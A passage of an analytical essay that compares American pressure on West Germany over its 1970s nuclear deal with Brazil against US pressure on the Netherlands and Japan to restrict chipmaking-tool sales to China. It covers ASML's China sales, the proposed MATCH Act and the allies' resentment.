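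The Dutch government gave Chinese buyers about six months to do this in 2023, between announcing its first controls and enforcing them. China's share of ASML's quarterly sales rose from 8 percent to 46 percent that year, according to Caixin Global. The figures may mix total and system sales, but that could not account for an increase this large.

Stockpiling is one explanation for the surge, but Caixin Global attributes it to ASML's backlog, the orders the company had accepted but not yet delivered. Because a machine may appear in the accounts long after the customer ordered it, high sales in a quarter need not mean that buyers were rushing to beat a deadline at the time. In October 2025, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, dismissed concerns about stockpiling, according to the financial website Parameter. He described "a very high cycle in China", which he expected to give way to "more reasonable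 business" the next year, the Taipei Times (2025) reported.

The explanations overlap, since an order that a customer places early out of fear also goes into the backlog. ASML would also rather not tell investors that its current sales came at the expense of later ones. But a single rush before September 2023 cannot explain why Chinese demand stayed so high. The Taipei Times gives China's share as 42 percent in the third quarter of 2025, two years after the rule took effect. It describes this as a share of overall business, though ASML's quarterly presentations normally count only machines. Either Chinese firms kept stockpiling because they expected more restrictions, which did follow in 2024 and 2025, or they were equipping factories they would have built anyway. Sales figures cannot show which explanation is right, but the number of scanners standing unused in China would help.

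ASML's forecasts give a rough normal level for its sales to China. In July 2025 the company expected China to account for about 25 percent of that year's sales, and it forecast about 20 percent for 2026. If 20–25 percent is normal, ASML sold China €3.1–4.6 billion more than usual in 2024 and €1.3–3.0 billion more in 2025. Not all of this was a gain from the controls, because some of it was ordinary backlog and the "normal" share already reflects a ban on EUV sales. But a return to 20 percent should not be counted as a loss caused by the controls, because ASML could not have expected to keep selling at the higher level.

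### Who would have bought the machines instead

The loss from refusing a customer depends on whether someone else will buy the machine. In 2024 and 2025 ASML had few buyers outside China to replace Chinese customers for its DUV scanners. Its annual report describes mainstream chipmaking outside China as weak, and strong Chinese demand offset this. Its total DUV sales fell from 374 machines in 2024 to 279 in 2025. A complete ban on DUV sales to China in those years would have left ASML with idle capacity.

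By late 2026 the AI boom had changed this. In October ASML reported quarterly sales of €11.7 billion, 55 percent more than a year earlier, and its managers said it would be unable to meet demand in 2027 and 2028, according to Huxiu's *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (2026). Customers were already discussing purchases for 2030. Contract liabilities, which include customers' advance payments, had risen from €3.4 billion to €9.3 billion since the start of the year. ASML expects its total sales to grow by at least €11 billion in 2026, which is more than its entire sales to China in 2025.

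Much of the new demand is for EUV scanners, so it cannot directly replace lost DUV business. But immersion scanners are also scarce. ASML (2026) put its capacity for that year at around 130 immersion scanners and planned to add 30 percent in 2027, with a possible further 30 percent in 2028. When a factory is sold out, a scanner refused to a Chinese buyer goes to another customer, perhaps at a similar price. ASML loses only if it would otherwise have expanded sooner to serve both customers.

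Kraftwerk Union had no such queue of customers to replace the Brazilian order if it fell through. American utilities ordered only seven nuclear power stations in 1975, and manufacturers from several countries were competing for the 18 ordered elsewhere. The West German government therefore had stronger commercial grounds for refusing the United States in 1977 than the Dutch government does now, even though less money was at stake.

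That advantage may not last, because chipmaking has always had booms and slumps. ASML warns in its annual report that countries seeking self-sufficiency could build too many factories and deepen the next slump. In a weak market, toolmakers would again struggle to replace lost Chinese orders.

### Japan's toolmakers

ASML's figures are a poor guide to Japan's losses. Most Japanese toolmakers sell both listed and unlisted equipment, so China's share of a company's sales would show how much trade survived but not how much the government prevented. Measuring the loss would require knowing how many licences the trade ministry refused and what the buyers bought instead.

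Some Japanese firms may even have gained from the "backfilling" that the MATCH Act's sponsors complain about. Any orders they won from American rivals this way should be subtracted from their losses under Japan's own controls, and could exceed those losses.

Nikon's position is less favourable. If only the Dutch had restricted immersion scanners, Chinese customers would have had a strong reason to turn to Nikon, ASML's only rival in that market. Japan's own rule removed much of that opportunity, so Nikon probably lost potential sales, which do not show up as a fall in its accounts.

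### Customers lost for good

A customer that is refused goods may learn to do without the supplier. The supplier then keeps losing sales after the controls end, and it can also lose sales of goods it was still willing to sell. For ASML, the worst case is a Chinese manufacturer that makes adequate DUV scanners, first for China and later for export.

In October 2026 Fouquet said that Chinese lithography firms posed no competitive threat because they had made little progress and lacked motivation, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). The remark about motivation is odd, because controls on foreign machines give Chinese firms and their government a strong reason to develop their own. ASML's annual report is more cautious and lists new competitors "driven by the ambition of self-sufficiency" among the company's risks.

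Investors are also nervous. Huxiu reports that rumours in July 2026 of a Chinese breakthrough in DUV, and later an announcement of new technology by the Chinese memory maker CXMT, each caused sharp falls in the shares of equipment companies. Such falls reflect investors' fears and don't show whether the risk will come true. But the market they fear losing is worth €7–9 billion a year to ASML, so even a modest chance of losing it would be a larger cost than the fall in sales in 2025.

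The controls would be responsible for only part of such a loss. China was trying to build a self-sufficient chip industry before 2022 and would presumably have supported its own toolmakers anyway. With the controls in place, Chinese chipmakers will probably accept inferior local machines sooner, because the alternative may be no machine at all. Continued sales of older scanners reduce the incentive to buy local machines, which gives the Dutch government a commercial argument for allowing those sales.

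West Germany similarly lost Brazil as a customer when Brazil turned to its own nuclear programme in 1978. German firms lost little business from this because Brazil could no longer afford many reactors from any supplier.

### Retaliation by the buyer

China can retaliate in ways that Brazil could not. ASML relies on Chinese rare earths for critical components, and Bloomberg expected the tighter export rules Beijing introduced in 2025 to affect the company, according to TrendForce. In its annual report, ASML also mentions Chinese mineral controls and warns that countermeasures could subject it to conflicting laws.

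It is much harder to show that the allies' chip controls caused any of this. China was in a wider trade conflict with the United States in 2025, and its mineral controls affected companies in many countries and industries. China also took measures against Japan in 2026, but the Associated Press linked them to the dispute over Taiwan. Counting these measures as a loss from the chip controls would require evidence that Beijing was responding to the limits on toolmakers. For now, retaliation is better treated as a serious risk than as a loss already suffered.

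Brazil's main bargaining asset was uranium it hoped to find. In mid-1975 officials reported a deposit of 50,000 tons, but two months later they cut the estimate to 1,500 tons. German geologists were looking for more, and the West German government was paying 80 percent of their exploration costs. If West Germany had cancelled the contract, it would have lost a possible future source of fuel, but Brazil had nothing that German industry already depended on.

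### The same calculation for both cases

The two cases can be compared by annual sales at risk, as a share of the supplier firm's sales and as a share of its country's exports. Sales at risk are those that would be lost if West Germany cancelled the whole Brazilian agreement, or if ASML stopped selling and servicing anything in China, and neither found another buyer.

The 12 billion marks comes to 800 million a year over the agreement's 15 years. Two reactors worth 6 billion, built over eight years, give almost the same figure, while a full order of eight reactors would double it. West German exports were roughly 220 billion marks in 1975. A reasonable guess for Kraftwerk Union's annual sales is 2–4 billion marks, if the 13,000 jobs made up most of its workforce. ASML's sales to China, the sum at risk, were €9.5 billion in 2025. Dutch goods exports are roughly €650–900 billion a year, depending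 on how statisticians treat goods that only pass through the country.

| | Kraftwerk Union and Brazil | ASML and China, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual sales at risk | 0.8 billion marks | €9.5 billion |
| Share of the firm's sales | 20–40% | 29% |
| Share of national exports | 0.4% | 1.1–1.5% |
| Estimated annual loss from restraint | About nil on this contract | €0–3 billion |
| Loss as a share of the firm's sales | About nil | 0–10% |
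| Loss as a share of national exports | About nil | 0–0.5% |

The last three rows use a different counterfactual, in which the restraint that governments adopted had never happened. The lower figure for ASML applies if early buying made up for the newer machines ASML could not sell. The upper figure applies if, without Dutch controls, China would have bought a third more than it did in 2025, mainly EUV and newer immersion scanners. No public figure shows how many of those machines Chinese firms would have ordered, so the upper figure is only an illustration. It also leaves out the permanent loss of customers and any retaliation.

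On these estimates, the Netherlands has about three to four times as much at risk, relative to exports, as West Germany did. The firms were about equally exposed. The claim that chip restraint costs far more therefore holds for the national economy, but it is doubtful for the firms unless Kraftwerk Union's sales were much larger than assumed here.

The gap is wider still when measured by profit. ASML's gross margin was 52.8 percent in 2025, so its Chinese sales would have brought in about €5 billion before research, overheads and tax if they were as profitable as the rest. Kraftwerk Union was selling reactors on subsidised credit in a market where earlier exports had lost money. The Dutch stand to lose more income than West Germany risked, but ASML has more orders than it can fill. Losing exports was a greater threat to the future of West Germany's reactor industry, which is why Schmidt talked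 to Vance about jobs.

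## How the United States applied pressure

An allied government may give up exports at Washington's request because it accepts the argument, gets something in return or fears the consequences of refusing. In the 1970s the United States mostly tried to persuade the sellers and directed its threats at the buyers. In the chip dispute it has increasingly relied on claiming legal authority over the sellers' own machines, which it could not have claimed over the German nuclear plants.

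### Quiet requests under Ford

In April 1975, US officials asked Bonn to delay the sensitive part of the Brazilian deal, but they offered only arguments. According to the embassy's telegram to the State Department, they said that Brazil was openly hostile to the NPT and wanted to be able to set off "peaceful" nuclear explosions. They also warned that the sale would undercut the common rules suppliers were about to discuss and push other exporters to add sensitive plants to their reactor offers. The West Germans answered that their cabinet might decide within two weeks, and that Brazil had already accepted stricter safeguards than the suppliers were likely to agree on. The American delegation thought Bonn might still wait for a first meeting of suppliers if the invitations went out within days. Bonn signed the deal at the end of June.

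Kissinger then let the matter drop in public. Schmidt had said that the Americans had not made "a single criticism" of the deal, and a Brazilian newspaper reported that Kissinger had guaranteed Washington's agreement to its terms. Vest thought this misleading and proposed sending a mild correction to Brazilian officials through the US ambassador and to Bonn through the West German embassy in Washington. It would have said that the United States wanted to limit bad publicity but had raised concerns about the sensitive plants at a high level. Kissinger rejected both messages. His reasons are unclear, but West Germany could fairly conclude from his silence that the US objection was not very serious.

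The Ford administration had more success changing the terms of the sale than stopping it. It got centrifuges dropped from the package and pushed West Germany to sign the separate safeguards agreement with the IAEA, according to the Wilson Center's *US Diplomatic Efforts Stalled Brazil's Nuclear Program in 1970s*. West Germany could make both changes without losing the order.

### The campaign of early 1977

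Carter made the dispute public in November 1976, before taking office, when he announced in a speech that he meant to block the German and French sales of reprocessing plants to Brazil and Pakistan. In January 1977 his vice-president, Walter Mondale, asked Schmidt to suspend the Brazilian agreement for a review. West German officials then reassured Brazil and, to a lesser extent, the United States. The Wilson Center suspects that these officials misled both countries.

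In February Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, and Joseph Nye, who led the State Department's work on non-proliferation, raised the matter with West German officials. An article in the magazine Der Spiegel dated a visit by Christopher to March, so he may have gone twice. Brazil's ambassador cabled the article home, and the Wilson Center Digital Archive has an English version, *Brazilian Ambassador to Bonn Reports on Soviet Pressure on West Germany* (1977). Christopher reportedly told Peter Hermes that Bonn should not send Brazil any enrichment or reprocessing plant. This went further than Mondale's request weeks earlier, which was only for a suspension.

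Schmidt wrote to Carter praising the inspections that Brazil had accepted, but Carter opposed exporting anything that would need such inspections. He objected that even a pilot plant would hold enough material for a bomb. In mid-March Genscher flew to Washington and argued that West Germany's credibility depended on honouring the contract, but he did not persuade Carter or Vance.

The Soviet ambassador, Valentin Falin, had already told Hermes at the start of March that his government shared the American reservations. Like Washington, it accepted the power stations but objected to the enrichment and reprocessing plants. Der Spiegel supposed that the Soviets hoped to ease their arms-control talks with Carter, and that they kept the approach quiet so that developing countries would not see them as America's accomplices. The magazine was reconstructing a secret conversation, but the Wilson Center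 considers its account consistent with Soviet behaviour among the nuclear suppliers.

Even together, the superpowers did not stop the contract, and Schmidt approved sending the blueprints at the end of that month. They may have persuaded Bonn that another such sale would do too much political damage, which would fit the timing of the June declaration. Neither the 1975 telegram nor Der Spiegel's article mentions a threat to punish West Germany. If US pressure produced the declaration, as McGoldrick judges, it probably worked by leaving Bonn isolated.

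### Reactor fuel as leverage

The United States could coerce its allies because in the mid-1970s it was the main supplier of enriched uranium for their reactors, and it attached conditions to the sales. A European company needed American consent to pass US-origin material to another country.

The United States used this control most clearly against Brazil. US officials pressed the Euratom Supply Agency, which handled nuclear material for the European Community, to stop all transfers to Brazil. In December 1975 Brazil's ambassador in Washington reported American opposition to a French transfer of US-origin material. The leverage could also work without an open threat, as when the Dutch worried about the American uranium that their enrichment plant at Almelo would need. Cutting off West German power stations would have been much harsher and would have strengthened the European case for fuel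 independence.

Congress tightened the conditions on fuel exports in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. The act required existing customers to grant new rights of consent, but it gave the Euratom countries a grace period, which presidents renewed year after year. Brazil got no such treatment. Westinghouse had supplied its first nuclear power station, Angra I, but the United States would not deliver the first replacement fuel unless Brazil accepted safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. In 1981 Alexander Haig, the new secretary of state, told Brazil's foreign minister that such rules were "aberrations" and suggested that the two governments could resolve the problem. They failed to do so, and Brazil eventually bought the fuel from Kraftwerk Union.

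Supplying fuel gave the United States strong leverage only while customers could not buy it elsewhere. It also gave Washington no legal control over the technology that worried it most, the jet nozzle. The Karlsruhe centre had developed the nozzle itself, so West Germany did not need an American licence to export it.

### Pressure on the buyers

The Symington amendment, a US law of 1976, threatened to end aid to countries that supplied or received enrichment or reprocessing technology without strict conditions. In practice it put more pressure on buyers, because South Korea and Pakistan depended on American aid and the suppliers, West Germany and France, did not.

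The United States had already used South Korea's dependence on it. In 1975 American officials warned Seoul that a reprocessing plant would endanger US financing for South Korea's next reactor and the country's whole relationship with Washington. South Korea gave up the plant, so France did not have to refuse the sale.

Pakistan was more determined. In August 1976 Kissinger offered it attack aircraft if it gave up the reprocessing plant it was buying from France, and warned that it could otherwise lose aid. Pakistan refused, and still wanted the plant after the United States suspended aid in 1977. The sale ended only when France withdrew.

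Brazil also faced both threats and incentives. In February 1977 its foreign minister, Antônio Azeredo da Silveira, sent President Geisel an assessment of what Washington might threaten or promise and how Brazil could respond. The pressure soured relations but did not make Brazil abandon the agreement. The pressure eased in the second half of Carter's term, when officials turned to more urgent matters in Europe.

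Washington has no similar option with chips, because China will not give up its factories in return for American loans or aircraft. Almost all the diplomatic pressure therefore falls on the countries that sell chipmaking tools.

### Restricting American firms first

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports by its own toolmakers before the Netherlands or Japan had agreed to any limits. It had acted similarly in the 1970s, when it refused to let Westinghouse supply sensitive nuclear plants and President Carter halted reprocessing at home. Going first helps counter the suspicion that security is a pretext for winning business, because American firms lose sales too.

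According to ChinaTalk's June 2026 analysis *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, Washington regularly adopted the stricter rule and gave the two allies time to follow. But a government that has already restricted its own firms cannot offer those restrictions in exchange for allied restraint.

The first talks took three months and stayed private. President Biden received the Japanese and Dutch prime ministers at the White House in January 2023, and officials reached the understanding later that month. No government has disclosed any concession made to either ally in return.

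### A legal claim over foreign machines

The United States could also control the machines directly. Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made machine needs a US licence for certain destinations if it is the direct product of American technology or software, or if it was made in a factory whose main equipment is such a product. A separate rule covers foreign goods that contain American parts, but for exports to China it normally applies only when controlled American content exceeds 25 percent of the goods' value.

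The chip rules resemble the consent rights the United States kept over uranium it had sold, since both extend US control to goods outside the country. The chip rules reach further, covering some goods that were never in the United States, because almost every advanced chipmaking machine depends on some American technology.

In October 2023 the United States lowered the 25 percent threshold for controlled American content to zero for certain older immersion scanners going to advanced Chinese factories. ASML then needed a US licence to ship those scanners there if they contained any such content. The rule exempted machines from a country that had put them on its own control list. The Dutch government did so in September 2024 and regained control of the licensing decisions. The United States had combined compulsion with an inducement, but the inducement was only the return of authority that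 the Netherlands had just lost.

Washington had less success in restricting servicing. In 2024 US officials asked the Netherlands and Japan to stop their firms from maintaining some of the advanced machines already in China, and signaled that they might otherwise use the foreign direct product rule against ASML and Tokyo Electron. That December the Commerce Department extended the rule to many chipmaking tools but exempted exports from more than 30 countries, including both allies. In June 2026, according to ChinaTalk, ASML and Tokyo Electron could still service lithography, deposition and etching tools at Chinese factories known to make advanced chips.

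ChinaTalk argues that the allies have implicitly accepted the American claim, because they let Washington use the rule to stop smugglers from moving banned tools through other countries. But the Dutch can accept American help against smuggling without accepting American control over a sale that Dutch law allows.

### The MATCH Act's clauses

The MATCH Act would add a timetable to this practice, with a penalty at the end. Baumgartner introduced the bill on 2 April 2026 with ten co-sponsors from both parties, according to the official text from the U.S. House of Representatives. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), an earlier print of the introduced bill, would ban certain tools for the whole of China and almost everything for certain factories.

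The countrywide ban would apply to tools that neither China nor any other "country of concern", such as Russia or Iran, makes in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. Officials would have 60 days to list these tools. The bill requires the list to include every immersion DUV scanner "regardless of overlay", so the limits of 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres in the Dutch rules would no longer matter. The list must also include equipment for etching at very low temperatures (cryogenic etching), depositing cobalt, and making the vertical connections through stacked chips.

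The factory ban covers sites that make advanced chips and sites linked to particular companies. The bill's opening declaration names 15 firms. Five make or design chips: SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and the memory maker YMTC. The other ten make equipment or supply the industry, among them the scanner maker SMEE. The binding clauses cover the five chip companies, every Chinese toolmaker, and their subsidiaries and research partners. Including the toolmakers would stop allied firms from selling parts for the machines China is building to replace allied ones. Existing factories in China that foreign companies own and run would be exempt.

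Any servicing at the restricted factories would need a licence, which officials would have to refuse. The definition of servicing includes remote software updates, training and maintenance advice. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese factories to calibrate machines and replace parts. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect the tools to stop working within a year without these staff, but it doubts this because most of the engineers are Chinese and could keep working for the factories, and Chinese suppliers could make some of the parts. It also estimates that servicing in China brings in as much as 25 percent of an allied company's income. That looks far too high for ASML, whose accounts suggest about 4 percent.

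The timetable in the introduced bill works as follows:

1. The Commerce and State departments open talks with the allies as soon as the act becomes law. Within 90 days they brief Congress on progress and on incentives that might help.
2. By day 150 they either certify that every allied supplier has adopted controls with "the same practical effect" or give Congress a list of those that have not. They can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking concrete steps.
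3. For each country on the list, the United States applies its own controls to the tools exported from there. It also prohibits almost all other exports from that country to the restricted factories and refuses licences for servicing.
4. If the country later adopts matching controls, the United States can lift its own. It must restore them within 60 days of finding that the country has weakened its rules.

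The bill's phrase about practical effect would let the Dutch keep a law that does not name China, provided they refused the same sales. The bill would give the United States jurisdiction over any machine with controlled American content, or with a chip presumed to depend on US technology for its design or manufacture. Nearly every modern machine contains such a chip, so the bill would cover almost all of them. It would expire after five years.

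ASML would lose about the same sales whichever government imposed the controls. JPMorgan estimated that the controls would reduce the company's expected 2028 revenue by 10 percent, according to the Taiwanese outlet Yam News. Complying would mainly let the Dutch government keep its own authority over licences.

### Amendments and the defence bill

For the committee session of 22 April 2026, Baumgartner offered a replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). It gave the allies more time and softened several clauses:

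| Clause | As introduced | Replacement text |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Licences for listed tools | Denied | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at restricted factories | Licence required and denied | Licence required |
| Chinese firms named in the text | 15 | None |
| Expiry | Five years | Five years |

Dropping the names had limited effect because the text still covers the factories of every Chinese toolmaker and refers to an earlier law that lists SMIC, CXMT and YMTC. The text also no longer names immersion scanners, but it uses a US control-list entry for lithography machines and sets aside one of that entry's limits, most likely the one on overlay. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* confirms that an amendment removed the blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools and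 left the core proposals intact.

Other changes made the bill tougher. Officials could now act against an ally that weakened its controls through its licensing practice, even if its published rules stayed the same. To do so, Washington would presumably need to know much more about individual Dutch licences, which the Dutch seldom discuss. The text also suggests removing the exemptions that allied countries have under US rules. Once controls took effect, the Commerce Department would write to the chief executives of allied toolmakers to explain the penalties.

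The replacement text also reflects the commercial motive, since it bars officials from granting an extension that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied companies. The bill's backers could argue that Congress would not keep supporting controls that hurt only American firms, but the clause also supports the allies' suspicion that Washington is protecting its own industry.

The committee then adopted another amendment by Baumgartner on a voice vote, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). It approved the bill with eight members voting against. The same day, it voted 44–0 for a separate bill on coordinating the chip supply chain with other countries, so the eight opponents probably objected to something other than cooperation with allies.

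By June, published accounts again gave the deadline as 150 days. ChinaTalk found the House and Senate versions identical in substance, although the Senate's puts more emphasis on "positive incentives" for the allies. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July members of Congress moved to add three measures on exports to China to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure attached to it is much more likely to become law.

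Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) described Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. It also reported that negotiators had kept the 150 days but that ASML would need US permission to service restricted tools instead of facing an outright ban. These terms are close to the April replacement text.

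The bill's prospects were still uncertain a few days later. Senator Jim Banks said that export-control measures, including one by Ricketts, were "baked into" the defence bill, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). But Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought the MATCH Act was too broad and said it might have to wait until the following year, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The House text of the defence bill, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dates from the evening of 8 December, when Congress had not yet voted on the package. None of its nine divisions is named for export controls, though a division called "Other Matters" could include the MATCH Act. A late removal would have a precedent, since the previous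 year's defence bill lost a measure on chip exports after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

The White House has kept its distance from the MATCH Act. Yam News reported that, according to a senior European official, the White House answered EU complaints by calling the bill Congress's own initiative. ChinaTalk expects such a division of roles to help in talks with Beijing, because US negotiators can say the law leaves them no choice. They could tell the Dutch the same thing. In 1977, by contrast, Congress encouraged Carter, but he made the demands himself.

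### The allies' own security reasons

American pressure explains little if the allies would have restricted the exports anyway. West Germany is the ally least likely to have restricted them without pressure. It saw no threat in Brazil and defended its contract with Brazil for two years, and it gave up future reprocessing sales only after the United States and the Soviet Union had both objected.

France had better reasons of its own to end its contract with Pakistan. It decided to do so even though Pakistan had refused to release it from the contract, which would have given it an excuse to go ahead. But France also stood to earn more from reprocessing foreign fuel at home, so the decision does not prove that it feared a Pakistani bomb. Japan has a more direct reason than the Netherlands to worry about Chinese military power.

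The evidence on whether the Dutch acted only under American pressure is mixed. Some of the aims the Dutch government stated in 2023, such as keeping the country's technological lead, are Dutch interests as much as American ones. In April 2025 it added measuring and inspection tools to its control list, although Washington, according to ChinaTalk, had made no substantive change to its own chip controls since December 2024. The Dutch government would have had less reason to do this if it were acting only under pressure. However, the December 2024 rules had expanded the US list, and the exemption for allies gave the Dutch a reason to keep their controls comparable.

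The most direct evidence that the United States compelled its allies comes from a former US official who told Lind and Mastanduno about "significant duress." But this is one person's account, from the American side. A government could also share US fears about China's army and still resist a longer list of controls, so the allies' refusals to restrict servicing do not show that they lacked security concerns.

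For West Germany, the most useful record would be the government's internal discussion of the June 1977 declaration, which could show whether ministers talked about the danger of reprocessing plants or about their relations with Carter. American papers on withholding fuel from Bonn would show whether officials considered coercion and rejected it. The minutes of the French council on nuclear exports could distinguish France's fear of a Pakistani bomb from its commercial motives.

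For the chip allies, the best evidence would be Dutch and Japanese assessments from before October 2022. The security explanation would be much stronger if officials had already recommended controls on immersion scanners by then, and weaker if the earliest such recommendations were replies to American requests. The text of the January 2023 understanding would show any concessions, and US notes from the 2024 servicing talks would show how explicit the threat was. Individual licence decisions would also help, especially refusals of sales that Washington had not asked the allies to stop.

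## How the allies resented the pressure

West German officials in 1977 and Dutch officials in 2026 made much the same complaint, that the United States was trying to decide what their firms could export. Anger at the pressure probably hastened West Germany's decision to go ahead with the Brazilian contract, but its government renounced new reprocessing exports less than three months later. The Dutch government is resisting further controls but has kept the ones it already had.

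In these complaints, the allies objected to losing sales and authority over their own exports, and they expressed distrust of American motives. A remedy for one grievance may do nothing for the others. Compensation could make up for lost sales, for example, but it would not satisfy a government that objects to taking orders.

### Bonn's legal and moral case

West Germany defended the Brazilian sale by appealing to Article IV of the NPT and to the principle that signed contracts must be kept. According to Hilfrich, German officials also argued on moral grounds that cancelling such deals would widen the gap between countries with nuclear technology and those without. Genscher called the American approach "technological colonialism". Peter Hermes told the Soviet ambassador that developing countries could not see why nuclear powers denied them technology while neglecting their own promises to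 disarm.

The argument let West Germany defend its commercial interest as a Brazilian right. West Germany also wanted developing countries to join future talks on export rules. Jessica Tuchman, who handled global issues on Carter's National Security Council, saw this as an attempt to weaken the rules. But Brazil had its own complaints. Its foreign minister rejected an American offer of guaranteed uranium partly because it would leave Brazil in a "permanent position of dependence".

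American officials answered the moral argument directly in February 1977. Joseph Nye said that all nuclear nations should suspend reprocessing and technology exports until they had studied the matter further. Warren Christopher said the United States would accept discrimination against developing countries if that prevented a nuclear catastrophe. The reply was honest, but it gave Bonn no reason to think its legal rights would matter much.

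### Suspicion of American business

When Fred Iklé, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, asked Bonn in March 1975 to delay the sale, Hermes feared a trap. He wrote that West Germany might lose the order and that "the Americans would ultimately step in". Genscher voiced the same suspicion to Brazil's foreign minister when they signed the agreement. After Carter announced in November 1976 that he would re-examine the deal, German companies speculated about "concealed interests". Schmidt later credited Carter with idealism, but told the Italian prime minister that much of American industry, politics and organised labour also had competitive motives.

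The suspicion that Washington had commercial motives was weak in one respect, since Westinghouse lost the Brazilian order because Washington refused to let it supply sensitive plants. But a common ban on such plants would have helped American firms by leaving every supplier to compete on reactors alone. Hilfrich thinks West Germany's own commercial interest influenced its view of American motives.

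German officials also discounted the objections by blaming American domestic politics. Genscher told several foreign officials that Congress, emboldened by Watergate, was using foreign policy to test its strength against the president. Kissinger encouraged this view by warning of trouble with Congress while calling the Brazilian and Iranian deals "quite reasonable". Some senators also offended the Germans. John Pastore complained that West Germany had not consulted the country whose troops protected it, and Stuart Symington suspected that the Germans wanted nuclear weapons themselves. By January 1977 Hermes attributed part of the opposition to "anti-German resentment".

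### Dissent inside the foreign ministry

Some West German diplomats agreed with the Americans. In February 1975 Hellmuth Roth, an ambassador who specialised in disarmament, wrote a memorandum raising the same doubts about safeguards as Washington. He wrote a stronger one before the signing, calling the claim that the sale was compatible with non-proliferation "self-delusion". Genscher suggested consultations in a handwritten note, but they never took place. The ministry shelved the memorandum in November as "no longer urgent".

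Günter van Well, who ran the ministry's political section, tried to limit the damage after the signing. In July 1975 he recommended a moratorium on further sales until the suppliers agreed on guidelines, and advised against the Iranian deal. Schmidt nevertheless told the Shah that November that West Germany would follow only its own interests. Even the new head of the ministry's trade section was surprised at how far the chancellor had exceeded his brief.

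The reasons Bonn gave way in June 1977 are disputed, but van Well, a senior official, had proposed a halt to new sales almost two years earlier, so the declaration had support at home and was not simply an American idea. American pressure may have helped the diplomats who had lost the argument in 1975, but it may also have made their position harder to defend in public, because conceding now looked like obeying Washington.

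### Schmidt and Carter

Schmidt was fairly accommodating at first. In November 1976, Walter Mondale asked him not to carry out the agreement before Carter took office, and Schmidt accepted that "political considerations" might force his government to give way. Otto Hauber, a disarmament specialist in the foreign ministry, wanted to use the blueprints to gain more time, but Hermes objected.

Schmidt had asked that Mondale's January visit to Bonn remain confidential. American newspapers then reported that Schmidt had agreed to look for ways to change the treaty, and Cyrus Vance said at a news conference that the administration hoped to make the enrichment and reprocessing plants unnecessary. Schmidt was angry because his government thought there was nothing to negotiate.

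Hermes went to Washington in February with no authority to renegotiate. When Christopher said that Brazil could use German technology to build a bomb, Hermes snapped, "India was supplied by others." As Hilfrich points out, Hermes was conceding that a civilian programme could lead to a weapon. Christopher warned of "highly unwelcome consequences" if Bonn sent the blueprints without further consultation. Berndt von Staden, the West German ambassador, was worried enough to write privately to Genscher, urging more flexibility and three-way talks with Brazil.

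At the end of March the Americans asked for comments within 72 hours on a statement Carter was about to make. Schmidt took this as an ultimatum. He told Vance that West Germany could not make its treaties depend on the consent of third parties, and that he would lose face with parliament and industry if he backed down. He then approved sending the blueprints and insisted that they leave before Carter spoke.

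Schmidt might have sent the blueprints that spring anyway, because Brazil and the German nuclear industry were pressing him to act. But the deadline seems to have determined when he sent them. Genscher had warned the Americans two weeks earlier that Bonn would be more flexible if it did not appear to be under American pressure. People in all the West German parties resented being lectured, including some who thought the American position had merit.

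Carter soon tried to repair the damage. In his statement on 7 April, he said he was not trying to impose his will on countries such as West Germany and France over reprocessing. A US official also told the European Commission that an embargo on uranium deliveries would end within six weeks. Hilfrich does not say the embargo was punishment for the Brazilian sale, but it shows that the Europeans had practical reasons to worry about American control of their fuel. After meeting Carter in London in May, Schmidt said the atmosphere between them was almost clear.

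The truce did not last. Schmidt called the US nuclear export law of 1978 an "unfriendly act". That April he told the American ambassador that there had hardly ever been so many irritations between the two countries as in the previous 15 months. In December, while discussing the world economy with the US treasury secretary, he brought up Brazil again and complained that the superpowers were working together to restrain their allies. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, blamed Schmidt for making it respectable in Germany to belittle an American president.

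The two leaders also quarrelled over the neutron bomb, missiles and human rights, so the Brazilian contract cannot explain all of their hostility. Hilfrich argues that the contract caused their first major dispute, which set the tone for the rest.

### French complaints about Washington and Bonn

France at first objected, much as West Germany did, that Carter was neglecting Europe's need for energy. In February 1977 Giscard and Schmidt discussed resisting his campaign together. But within weeks Jean-Marie Soutou of the French foreign ministry was telling German officials that a ban on technology exports was not discrimination, because the issue was military.

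The French then turned their anger on West Germany. Giscard feared that the reprocessing technology it was sharing with Brazil might have come from France, and told Schmidt, "we do not like to become your accomplices". Soutou also disliked the Germans' repeated justifications of the sale, which suggested that more would follow. In August 1978 he told the Americans that the West Germans needed help to become more reasonable. Some historians believe that the German declaration of June 1977 owed more to French pressure than to American pressure.

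France could drop its complaint because Carter's plans left its own reprocessing business intact. West Germany had no such consolation, and it resented the Netherlands too. When the Dutch held up Urenco's fuel for Brazil, Schmidt said he would not let their parliament reduce West Germany to a "third-rate country". The Dutch now make a similar sovereignty argument against Washington.

### The Hague's turn to open opposition

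In 2023 the Dutch government presented its new controls as serving Dutch interests and hardly mentioned American pressure. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* describes the Dutch and Japanese measures as significant and often discreet, and attributes them partly to US pressure. The quiet approach helped limit Chinese retaliation, but it makes any resentment at the time hard to detect.

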